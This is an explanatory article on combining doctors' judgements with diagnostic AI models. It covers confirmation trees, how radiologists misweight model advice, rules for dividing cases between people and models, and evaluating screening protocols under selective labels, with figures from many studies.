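Independent errors are unlikely in practice, since a case that fools one doctor will often fool another. Berger and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than their accuracies would produce by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose kappa is 0.5 between the doctors and 0.3 between the first doctor and the model. In the formulas that Berger and colleagues use, the second doctor then behaves like someone who copies the first doctor's answer half of the time, and the model like one that copies it 27% of the time, with everyone's overall accuracy unchanged. When the first doctor is right, the model is right 90.4% of the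 time and the second doctor 90%. When the first doctor is wrong, these figures fall to 63.3% and 40%. The tree's accuracy is now

0.8 × 0.904 + 0.8 × 0.096 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.633 × 0.4 = 84.3%,

slightly worse than the model alone. The doctors overrule the model correctly in 6.9% of cases and wrongly in 7.6%.

| | Independent errors | Only the doctors' errors correlated | All errors correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
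| Confirmation tree | 91.2% | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| Majority of three doctors | 89.6% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Model alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Most of the loss comes from the doctors' similarity to each other, not to the model. The second doctor is there to catch the first one's mistakes, and does this poorly if both tend to make the same ones.

Results on real data resemble those in the last column. Berger and colleagues ran the tree on old decisions from six datasets, two about skin cancer and the others about deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. Each skin cancer set had 100 images, 20 of them melanomas, which about 150 dermatologists had judged. The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote by about 10 percentage points on one skin cancer set and 9 on the other. Across all six datasets, it needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than the vote, but it was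 always less accurate than the model alone.

A service might still prefer the tree, because at least one doctor agrees with every final decision. The service can also adjust the model's cutoff to choose which errors to avoid. If the model flags everyone, a flag from either doctor is enough, and if it flags nobody, both doctors have to flag the patient. In every dataset, at least one cutoff gave the tree a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than the majority vote.

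The skin cancer results probably understate what doctors could add in a clinic. Like the model, the dermatologists had only a single image to judge from, so they had little chance to use information the model lacked. A dermatologist with a patient in the room can feel the mole and ask whether it has changed.

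## Should doctors see the model's output on the cases they keep?

No doctor in a confirmation tree sees the model's answer. With approved diagnostic software, a doctor usually decides every case with the program's output on the screen. Seeing the output can make a doctor's decisions worse, even though the doctor is free to ignore it, because the doctor may count evidence twice when the model has used it too. A large experiment with radiologists found that this happens.

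### What 227 radiologists did with the advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the model's probability for each finding, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and the X-ray with both. Every radiologist worked under all four, so differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain the results. A group of 68 also read the same patients' X-rays with and without the model's output, to show how it changed an individual radiologist's assessments.

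The model, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and uses only the image. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital set the reference standard by assessing every patient, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

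The model did better than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Seeing its output moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the model's, but their answers came no closer to the panel's on average, and they spent about 4% longer on each patient. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the average distance from the panel's answers by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The model's output improved the radiologists' assessments when it gave a finding a very low probability, but made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The output also tended to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm the assessments of those who had been correctly confident that there was nothing to find.

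"Better" here means closer to the opinion of a panel of five experts, because most chest findings have no definitive test. The panel also saw the clinical history, so giving radiologists the same history could have brought them closer to the panel even where the panel was wrong. The main results held when Agarwal and colleagues dropped ambiguous cases and when they used the other participants' opinions as the standard. But every version of the standard consists of people's readings of X-rays, so if a model detected something people generally miss, it would not be counted as correct.

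### Two errors in using the model's evidence

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the readings that the 68 radiologists had made both ways. It describes a radiologist's log-odds after seeing the output as

b × (the evidence in the model's output) + d × (the radiologist's own log-odds).

Someone who reasoned perfectly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the part of the model's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists gave the model's evidence too little weight, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They also treated all of it as new, although it came from the same X-ray they had examined.

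Suppose 20% of patients have a cloudy area in the lungs. A radiologist notices a faint patch and puts the probability at 50%, while the model gives 40%. Suppose the model has already used everything the radiologist noticed, so the correct probability is 40%.

A probability of 40% means odds of 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the average patient. Treated as an independent opinion, the model's output therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 2.67. The radiologist's own odds are 1, so giving the output full weight would raise them to 2.67, or a probability of 73%. With a weight of 0.26, the output multiplies the odds by only 1.29, which gives a probability of 56%. (The 0.88 makes no difference here, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.) The radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 50% to 40% but raised it to 56%.

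The table adds a case in which the model is confident that the lungs are clear.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the output | 50% | 50% |
| Counts the shared evidence twice, at full weight | 73% | 8% |
| Makes both errors | 56% | 34% |
| Correct answer | 40% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, the model's output helps, but the radiologist adjusts their assessment much less than they should, and the model alone would have done far better. In the left-hand column, the output does harm. Underweighting the output cannot cause that harm by itself, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake still adjusts in the right direction. In this case, underweighting even limits the harm from double counting.

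The data support this account. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how double counting should affect them, and measured error on a scale from 0 (complete agreement with the panel) to 1. In the 25% of readings where the advice should still have helped, the average error fell by 0.095. In the 22% where double counting should have pushed radiologists the wrong way, it rose by 0.042. In the rest, where the theory makes no clear prediction, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these changes almost cancel, so the average effect was close to zero.

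The effect of the advice also varied among radiologists, and 48% of them did better with it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined all 15 findings for which the model gave a probability and found that average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the output. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more, and so did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. But these links are too weak to decide who should see the output. A typical difference in either trait went with a difference of well under one percentage point in the gain, and an earlier analysis of 140 of these radiologists had found no consistent link between unaided performance and the gain.

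### Doctor alone or model alone

Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to divide the cases. For each value of the model's probability, they compared the model alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the model's output. They priced a reading at $10 and inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss.

For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As misses become more expensive, the radiologists' share grows to as much as 51% of cases, and they should read most of those without seeing the model's output. Compared with radiologists reading every case unaided, this division reduces the harm from errors and saves about $4.90 a case.

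The pattern in the table explains why few cases are left for doctor and model to read together. When the model is confident, its advice helps the radiologist, but the model does even better alone. The radiologist does better without the advice when the model is unsure. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, assisted reading would be the best choice for many more cases.

The data from this experiment are public as Collab-CXR. Sun and colleagues' router reached 97.5% accuracy on this dataset, but only when assisted radiologists were one of its options. Agarwal and colleagues found in the same data that assisted radiologists were rarely the best choice. The analyses differ because Sun and colleagues used pooled readers, but the conflict is another reason to doubt the 97.5% figure.

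A hospital could also ask the radiologist for an opinion without showing the model's output, then use a formula to combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent judgments in this way over giving the radiologist the model's advice. In the X-ray data, such a formula had an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone. However, radiologists who know that a formula will dilute their opinion may start to exaggerate it.

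### Predicting how people will do with advice

Dividing the X-rays this way assumes that radiologists would read their share as they did in the experiment. But doctors may change what they expect to find if they know that the model handles the easy cases, and they may look less carefully if they see a confident prediction. Testing every design on real doctors would take far too long.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, propose a shortcut. Let x be a calibrated probability from the model that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. V(x) is the share of cases that people get right when they are shown x. If the model decides, it answers "yes" when x is above one half and "no" when it is below, and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The model should therefore decide a case when

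max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

They estimated V(x) by having 1,501 members of the public judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and they could search the web themselves. Two values show how the rule works:

- At x = 0.5, the model would get 50 of every 100 statements right. People got 62 right, so they should keep these statements.
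- At x = 0.24, the model would call every statement false and get 76 of 100 right. People got about 73 right, so the model should take these.

In the second case, people could have matched the model by answering "false" every time. They did worse because most of their overrides were wrong. The curves cross at 0.33 and 0.69, so people should decide only the statements between those values.

V(x) already reflects people's biases and effort, so there is no need to model either. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, not on how the system produced it. For example, people who know only that 57% of the statements they receive are true should be as accurate as people who see a 57% probability for one particular statement. If this assumption holds, the single curve V(x) predicts the results of untested designs.

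### Five designs on trial

To test the predictions, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried five designs on another 2,000 people, each of whom judged eight statements under each design.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model if confident, otherwise people | The model's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model if confident, otherwise people | No advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
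| People | The model's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The least accurate one was for people judging everything without advice, who did better than expected, probably because the statements the model is confident about are also easier for people.

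Once the model had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense, because the model's probability carries little information about the cases left to people. The V(x) curve is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so it hardly matters whether a person sees 0.4 or 0.6. People were still useful, since the best design beat full automation (73.3%) by 1.6 points.

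A formula using both the model's probability and the participants' own assessments would have reached 75.3%, barely more than the best design. So in this task, dividing the cases between the model and the participants did almost as well as combining their assessments could have.

Like the radiologists, the participants underused the advice, but for a different reason. They gave the model's advice roughly the right weight but trusted their own judgement far too much. When they said they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight underweighting of the model's advice would have raised it by only 0.1. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model's prediction was certain than when it was completely uncertain, but this made their own judgements only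 slightly worse.

### What a better model changes

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used V(x) to estimate the effect of a better model without recruiting more people. They kept V(x) the same and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to the web. Sol alone is right on 86.4% of the statements. If people judged every statement with Sol's advice, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. The best hybrid reaches 86.7%. It assigns people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and most of these are close to the cutoffs, where people are barely better than the model.

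Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because it assumes that people would do as well on statements where Sol has low confidence as they did on those where GPT-4o had low confidence. GPT-4o had no web search, so participants with a search engine had an obvious advantage over it. Sol is a much stronger model and can search the web, so the statements where it still has low confidence are probably hard for members of the public too.

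These percentages should not be applied to medicine. The participants were lay people checking facts that anyone could look up, whereas a doctor has years of training and can examine the patient. For doctors with information that the model lacks, V(x) might exceed max(x, 1 − x) over a much wider range of x, and the model would then take fewer cases.

The method is easier to apply elsewhere than the numbers are. A hospital whose doctors already see a calibrated score could estimate its own curve from cases with a known diagnosis, but it would have to compare expected costs instead of accuracy. In the earlier example, clearing a patient with a 2% risk had an expected cost of 0.40, so the model should clear such patients only if the average cost of assisted doctors' decisions, including the doctors' time, is higher than that.

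### When a doctor has to decide every case

The case for showing doctors the model's output is strongest where the law, a guideline or patients' wishes require a doctor's decision. The test is then whether doctors do better with the output than without it, and the model's performance on its own no longer matters. In the fact-checking experiment, advice raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when people had to judge everything. A signal with only three levels did just as well as exact probabilities, so a traffic-light display might be enough.

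In recent studies of language models in diagnosis, comparing assisted physicians with unaided ones can give a very different result from comparing them with the model alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports full end-to-end success on rare-disease cases for 0.8% of unaided physicians' attempts, 10.0% with the model's help and 21.3% for the model alone. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), advice led physicians to correct between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, though they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial in which help made little difference: physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians improved whether they saw the model's opinion before or after forming their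 own, but they were not clearly better than the model alone.

Older experiments fit this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

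In one set of experiments in the review, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone at one task and worse at another. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. If so, assistance works best on tasks where doctors are still more accurate than the model, and there are fewer of these as models improve.

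This meta-analysis has little bearing on hybrid protocols, although people sometimes take it as evidence against combining people and AI in general. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

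### Can doctors learn to use the advice?

If the problem is how people weigh the model's evidence, training might fix it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers included feedback on which answers were correct.

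People and AI together did somewhat better with feedback. They beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 with feedback and fell short of it by 0.17 without, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether they were right to believe them. But no study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and the 0.30 gain comes from only 24 of the 370 results, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

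Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the correct answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much, although 30 or 40 statements may be too few to unlearn the habit. Doctors would often have a harder time learning, because they find out the true diagnosis late or never. A hospital could get around this by training them on old cases with known outcomes. The training would also have to address the right mistake, because telling radiologists to trust the model more would correct their underweighting but make their double counting worse. In the example above, it would move the radiologist's estimate from 56% towards 73%, when the correct answer was 40%.

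Doctors change how they use a program over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the software flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may just have started deferring to it. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too insensitive a measure to show which happened.

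### Showing the output only where it helps

A service that must leave every decision to a doctor can still choose when to show the output. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing it on a given kind of case as

(people's error rate without the output) − (their error rate with it).

The value of showing doctors the model's output is the reduction in their error rate. If they get 30% of certain cases wrong without the output and 22% wrong with it, the value is 8 percentage points. The best policy is to show the output on the cases where its value is highest, up to whatever limit the service sets, and never where the value is negative. To estimate the value, a service needs cases that some doctors have judged with the output and others have judged without it.

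One test of showing advice selectively used existing decisions about fraudulent emails and noisy photographs. On the emails, always showing advice lowered average accuracy from 79% to 76%, while letting a program show it on up to 30% of them raised accuracy to 81%. On the photographs, always showing advice raised average accuracy from 77% to 85%, and selective display added about one more point. These gains are fragile. The email test set had only 200 emails, so the two-point gain there amounts to about four emails. More tellingly, showing advice on the hardest emails never did better than showing none, so the model's advice doesn't necessarily help with cases that people find hard.

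In two further experiments with 545 lay participants, Giacchetta and colleagues compared their policy with letting people request advice. The policy did better on the photographs (80% against 77%) and no better on the emails (82% against 83%). People followed 96% of the email advice they requested, but only 85% of the advice that appeared unasked. Neither experiment included a group that always saw the advice or one that never did, so they did not test whether selective display beats those simpler policies in live use.

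For the chest X-rays, selective display would mean showing the model's output when the model is confident that a finding is absent and hiding it when the model is unsure. Most of the cases where the output helps are ones the model would take over if the rules allowed it, so selective display is mainly useful where the rules forbid that. A service that can automate the confident cases gains little by showing the output on the rest, and with radiologists like those in the experiment, it would do better to hide it.

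Doctors can learn something from the model even when its output is hidden. A radiologist who knows that the program withholds predictions when its confidence is low can infer from a missing prediction that the case is difficult. This may help. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which people did better when they were told that a model had passed a case to them, without being told its prediction. But in the X-ray experiment, whether radiologists saw the output never depended on the model's confidence, so a hospital that wanted to hide uncertain predictions would have to find out how its own radiologists respond when a prediction is missing.

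## How can a protocol be evaluated when the truth is known for only some patients?

To compare doctors with a model, an evaluator has to know which patients were ill. A breast screening programme mostly learns this about the women it recalls, because women whose mammograms look normal aren't sent for biopsies. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select whose outcomes appear in the data. Medical researchers use the term verification bias for the errors it causes in measures of accuracy.

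Suppose doctors recall 300 of 10,000 women and find 50 cancers. A model then reads the same mammograms. It flags 200 of the 300 recalled women, including 46 of the 50 with cancer, and 50 women the doctors did not recall. Five of the women flagged only by the model have cancer, as do five women whom neither the doctors nor the model flagged. Without follow-up, nobody learns about these ten cancers, and all 50 of the model's extra flags count as false alarms.

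| | Doctors, as recorded | Model, as recorded | Doctors, in truth | Model, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 50 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 92% | 83% | 85% |
| False alarms | 250 | 204 | 250 | 199 |

The doctors' recorded sensitivity is 100% by construction, because the only cancers in the record are the ones they found. The model is actually better than the doctors on both sensitivity and false alarms, but when judged against the record it appears to miss cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

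In real data, measured sensitivity can depend heavily on which cancers are counted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google model on the old mammograms of 115,973 British women. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers that screening had found, and 54.1% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The lower figure is the better result for the model, because the first human reader caught only 43.7% of the same cancers.

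### The bias depends on who orders the tests

If the model had chosen whom to recall in the invented example, its 250 flags would have led to 51 diagnoses. The model's recorded sensitivity would then be 100%, and the doctors' would be 46 out of 51, or 90%. Once a hybrid protocol is running, women whom the model clears get no further tests, so the cancers it misses go unrecorded until symptoms appear or the next screening finds them. A service that monitored only the cancers its protocol found would conclude that the model never missed any.

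The record can also make the model look better than it is when doctors chose which patients to test. Suppose an emergency department tests 200 of 1,000 patients with the same recorded features and finds 20 heart attacks. A model trained on the tested patients gives everyone with those features a 10% risk. An evaluator who applies this rate to the other 800 will think the doctors missed 80 heart attacks. But the doctors may have skipped those patients because they looked well, which the record doesn't show. If the untested patients' true risk was 1%, the doctors missed only eight heart attacks.

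A common statistical correction gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. This works only if the recorded features account for every relevant difference between the two groups, and if every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition rarely holds, because the cases that people find very easy to dismiss never receive a label. Weighting can't correct for these cases because no tested patients resemble them.

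### Follow-up and expert panels

The reference standard is whatever an evaluation takes as the truth. In screening, this usually means waiting to see who becomes ill. Britain invites women for screening every three years, so Kelly and colleagues' 39 months of follow-up covered both interval cancers and those found at the next screening.

Using follow-up to establish the truth means assuming that a cancer diagnosed during the period was detectable at the start, and that a cancer present at the start will be diagnosed by the end. Neither is always true, and a longer period makes the second assumption safer but the first less safe. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of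 them. The other 69% are hard to count as mistakes by the original readers, although a model might detect something in them that people can't see.

Follow-up can also make a flag look correct when the model marked the wrong place. The model that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the exact site of the cancer in only 58% of the flagged cases whose location they could check. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, another model marked the right place in 35% and a wrong place in 24%. A radiologist who investigated the wrong place might find nothing and wrongly reassure the woman. Counting flags by woman rather than by location therefore overstates how many cancers a model would help detect earlier.

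An expert panel can give an answer for every patient without the wait. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists panels, additional laboratory tests and later outcomes as possible standards, and notes that the right one can differ from task to task. A panel suits the grading of diabetic retinopathy, which depends on what a photograph shows. It is a poor choice for testing whether a model detects cancer earlier than people can, for the same reason as with the chest X-rays. The experts should judge the images without seeing the doctors' or the model's answers, which may bias them towards one or the other.

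### Learning from doctors who test more

Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem in a 2018 study of bail. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The study used the fact that some judges are stricter than others even though they receive similar defendants.

A medical version might involve two emergency doctors who each see 1,000 similar patients. One tests 300 and finds 45 heart attacks, and the other tests 200 and finds 34. The evaluator takes the first doctor's 300 patients, whose test results are all known, and removes the 100 with the lowest risk according to the model, as if they had not been tested. If the remaining 200 include 40 heart attacks, using the model would have cut testing to the second doctor's level and still found six more heart attacks than that doctor's tests did.

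The comparison assumes that the first doctor is no better than the second at noticing things the record leaves out. Otherwise, some of the six extra heart attacks should be credited to the first doctor rather than the model. The comparison can show what happens when a model cancels tests, but not what happens when it orders them for patients whom even the more liberal doctor did not test.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2022 study of heart-attack testing used later health outcomes to assess untested patients. Many patients with a high predicted risk left the emergency department untested and went on to have serious heart problems or die, so the doctors had not simply recognised that they were well. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit. As a further check, the study compared shifts whose staff tested more with shifts whose staff tested less, and the results agreed.

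Finding that the same doctors test both too much and too little helps to distinguish poor information from different incentives as the cause. Fear of lawsuits could explain too many tests and pressure to save money could explain too few, but neither easily explains both. This evidence is limited because later events are only a proxy for the missing test result. A patient may die of an unrelated cause, and a small heart attack may go unrecorded.

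### Putting limits on what nobody observed

Sometimes there is no follow-up and no convenient variation between doctors. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, propose that evaluators state how different the untested patients could be, then calculate the range of results that fits. For patients with recorded features x, the evaluator sets a lower and an upper limit on

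P(ill, given untested and x) − P(ill, given tested and x).

For the 1,000 emergency patients, of whom doctors tested 200 and found 20 ill, the overall risk depends on the assumption as follows:

- With no assumption, the other 800 could all be healthy or all be ill, so the risk is between 2% and 82%.
- If untested patients are at most as likely to be ill as tested ones, it is between 2% and 10%.
- If they are also at least a fifth as likely to be ill, it is between 3.6% and 10%.

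This method can build on the earlier ones, because a proxy outcome or a comparison of strict and lenient doctors can supply the limits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives a range when the decision maker has private information. It gives a single answer only by assuming that the recorded features explain whose outcomes are missing.

It is often more useful to calculate how different the untested patients would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the mammography example, the model caught 46 of the 50 cancers that the doctors caught, so it catches more than they do if at least five of the 50 women whom only it flagged have cancer. Cancers that both missed don't affect the comparison. Five cancers would be a rate of 10%, compared with 17% among the women the doctors recalled. But the doctors had judged the 50 women flagged only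 by the model to be healthy, so a rate well below 10% would not be surprising, and the old records can't show whether the model catches more cancers.

Examining some of the 50 could provide an estimate of the missing rate. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes such an experiment at a company hiring software engineers. An algorithm randomly overrode the human screeners, so some candidates whom only the algorithm favoured got an interview. The interviewers didn't know who had picked them. The candidates favoured only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than those whom both had chosen. A screening programme could likewise recall a random half of the women flagged only by the model. In the example, this would add 25 recalls per 10,000 women, most of which would find no disease. Repeated over several hundred thousand women, it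 would give a good estimate.

### Randomising who gets the advice

A randomised experiment can compare doctors with and without a model's advice even if nobody learns the truth about the untested patients. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove this for bail decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, and the same argument applies to screening.

Suppose a programme randomly assigns 10,000 women to radiologists who see the model's output and 10,000 to radiologists who don't. The unaided radiologists recall 300 women and find 50 cancers. The others recall 280 and find 54. Nobody knows the total number of cancers, C, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. The unaided radiologists missed C − 50 and the aided ones C − 54, so advice prevented four misses whatever C is. It also prevented 24 false alarms, since the recalled women had tests. If a miss is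 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the advice saved 104 units of harm. The programme still can't calculate either group's sensitivity, but it doesn't need to. (With numbers this small, four cancers could easily be chance.)

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court gave the judge a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 69.9% when it was not, but showing it did not make the decisions significantly more accurate.

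The tool never decided alone in the experiment, but the data can still be used to compare its accuracy with the judge's. The two can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. If the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the outcome is known. It is missing only when the judge set cash bail and the tool would have released the person, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases the judge decided without the tool's advice. Assuming first that none of these people needed cash bail, and then that all of them did, gives a range for the difference between tool and judge. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who didn't need it than the judge did.

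A hospital could therefore learn something about automation from a trial in which doctors decide every case. Its data would lack the true diagnosis only for patients whom the model would have tested but the doctors did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues also derive a cautious protocol from these ranges. It minimises the worst-case harm compared with leaving every decision to people, so it overrides them only on strong evidence.

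The method requires that advice on one case does not affect decisions on others. A radiologist who reads hundreds of mammograms with the model's output may learn from it and read the unaided ones differently, which would hide part of the effect. Randomising whole clinics instead of patients would reduce this problem but require many more patients.

### Why a replay differs from the real protocol

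Most studies of hybrid protocols replay old decisions, as the Danish simulations did. Even with perfect follow-up, the results may differ from what would happen in a clinic, because the doctors who made those decisions were working under another protocol, with a different mix of cases.

The second opinion in double reading is also not always independent of the first. In four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. In those services, a replay that replaces the first reader with a model still uses second opinions that were partly reactions to the original reader's decisions.

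Arbitration is affected most, because the model creates disagreements that no arbitrator has considered. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* simulates arbitrators who are as accurate as the real ones were, and notes that this ignores any change in radiologists' behaviour. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used human arbitrators instead. It replaced the second reader with the Google model on the old mammograms of 45,602 women, and had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. The table gives the share of cancers flagged. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts.

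| Cancers | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and model, before | Person and model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

The model's lead of almost ten percentage points shrank to 1.2 because the arbitrators overruled most of its early detections. Kelly and colleagues had reported 17.7% more cancers detected with the same model, but their simulation stopped before arbitration. The arbitrators were sometimes right to object, since the model had failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer.

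The screening service had found all of the cancers in the top row, but when new pairs of readers arbitrated the same women's images, they dismissed about 7% of those cancers. Comparing the model's new arbitrations with the historical record would therefore have made the model look unfairly worse than people, so Warren and colleagues repeated the arbitration for both sides of the comparison. Their readers still knew that no patient's care depended on the answer, and some may have dismissed doubtful cases more readily than they would in a clinic.

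### From replay to randomised trial

The designs below run from the weakest evidence about a protocol to the strongest.

| Design | Women whom only the model flags | Do readers respond to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old decisions | No tests, only follow-up | No |
| Silent running | No tests, only follow-up | No |
| Reader study on old cases | No tests, only follow-up | Yes, but no patient is affected |
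| Paired reading | Possible recall for tests | Partly |
| Randomised trial | Whatever the protocol prescribes | Yes |

Replays, such as the doctor-level test of Feng and colleagues, are cheap and can rule out bad protocols.

In silent running, the model reads new patients' images as they arrive, but nobody sees its output. This tests whether it works on today's patients and equipment. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants whose area under the ROC curve fell on new patients from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91. Kelly and colleagues also ran their model silently at 12 London sites. With a threshold based on mammograms from 2016, it flagged 11% to 12% of women in 2023, while the first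 human readers flagged 4% to 5%. The model still ranked the women well, but a service using it with that threshold would have sent a very large number of cases to arbitration.

Silent running does not address the problem of selective labels. There is also no agreed method for silent running. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found widely varying terms and reporting, and no formal guidance.

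In paired reading, doctors and the model both assess every patient, and a flag from either can lead to tests. This gives outcomes for cases on which they disagree. But because every patient benefits from both assessments, the design can't show what happens to patients when no doctor reads their case. If arbitrators decide which flags lead to a recall, some labels can still be missing, because patients whose model flags are dismissed may not be tested.

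A randomised trial assigns each group of patients to one complete protocol, so its results include the protocol's effects on how doctors behave. It can compare patients' outcomes without establishing every patient's true diagnosis. Counting the cancers found is not enough to compare protocols, because a protocol that recalls more women will usually find more cancers, possibly including some that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening missed, and *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* cites a proposal to judge AI by them. Trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* recommends using old data and silent running to choose the model before the trial.

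### How much worse is acceptable?

A protocol that saves doctors' time can be worth adopting even if it is no more accurate than current practice. In that case, researchers test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new protocol is not worse than current practice by more than a margin fixed in advance. If d is the new protocol's sensitivity minus that of current practice and Δ is the margin, the new protocol passes when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for d is above −Δ.

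Non-inferiority is a stricter requirement than finding no significant difference, which a small study can easily do. Warren and colleagues set a margin of 5 percentage points. Sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with the model, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2, so the model would have passed even with a margin of 1 point.

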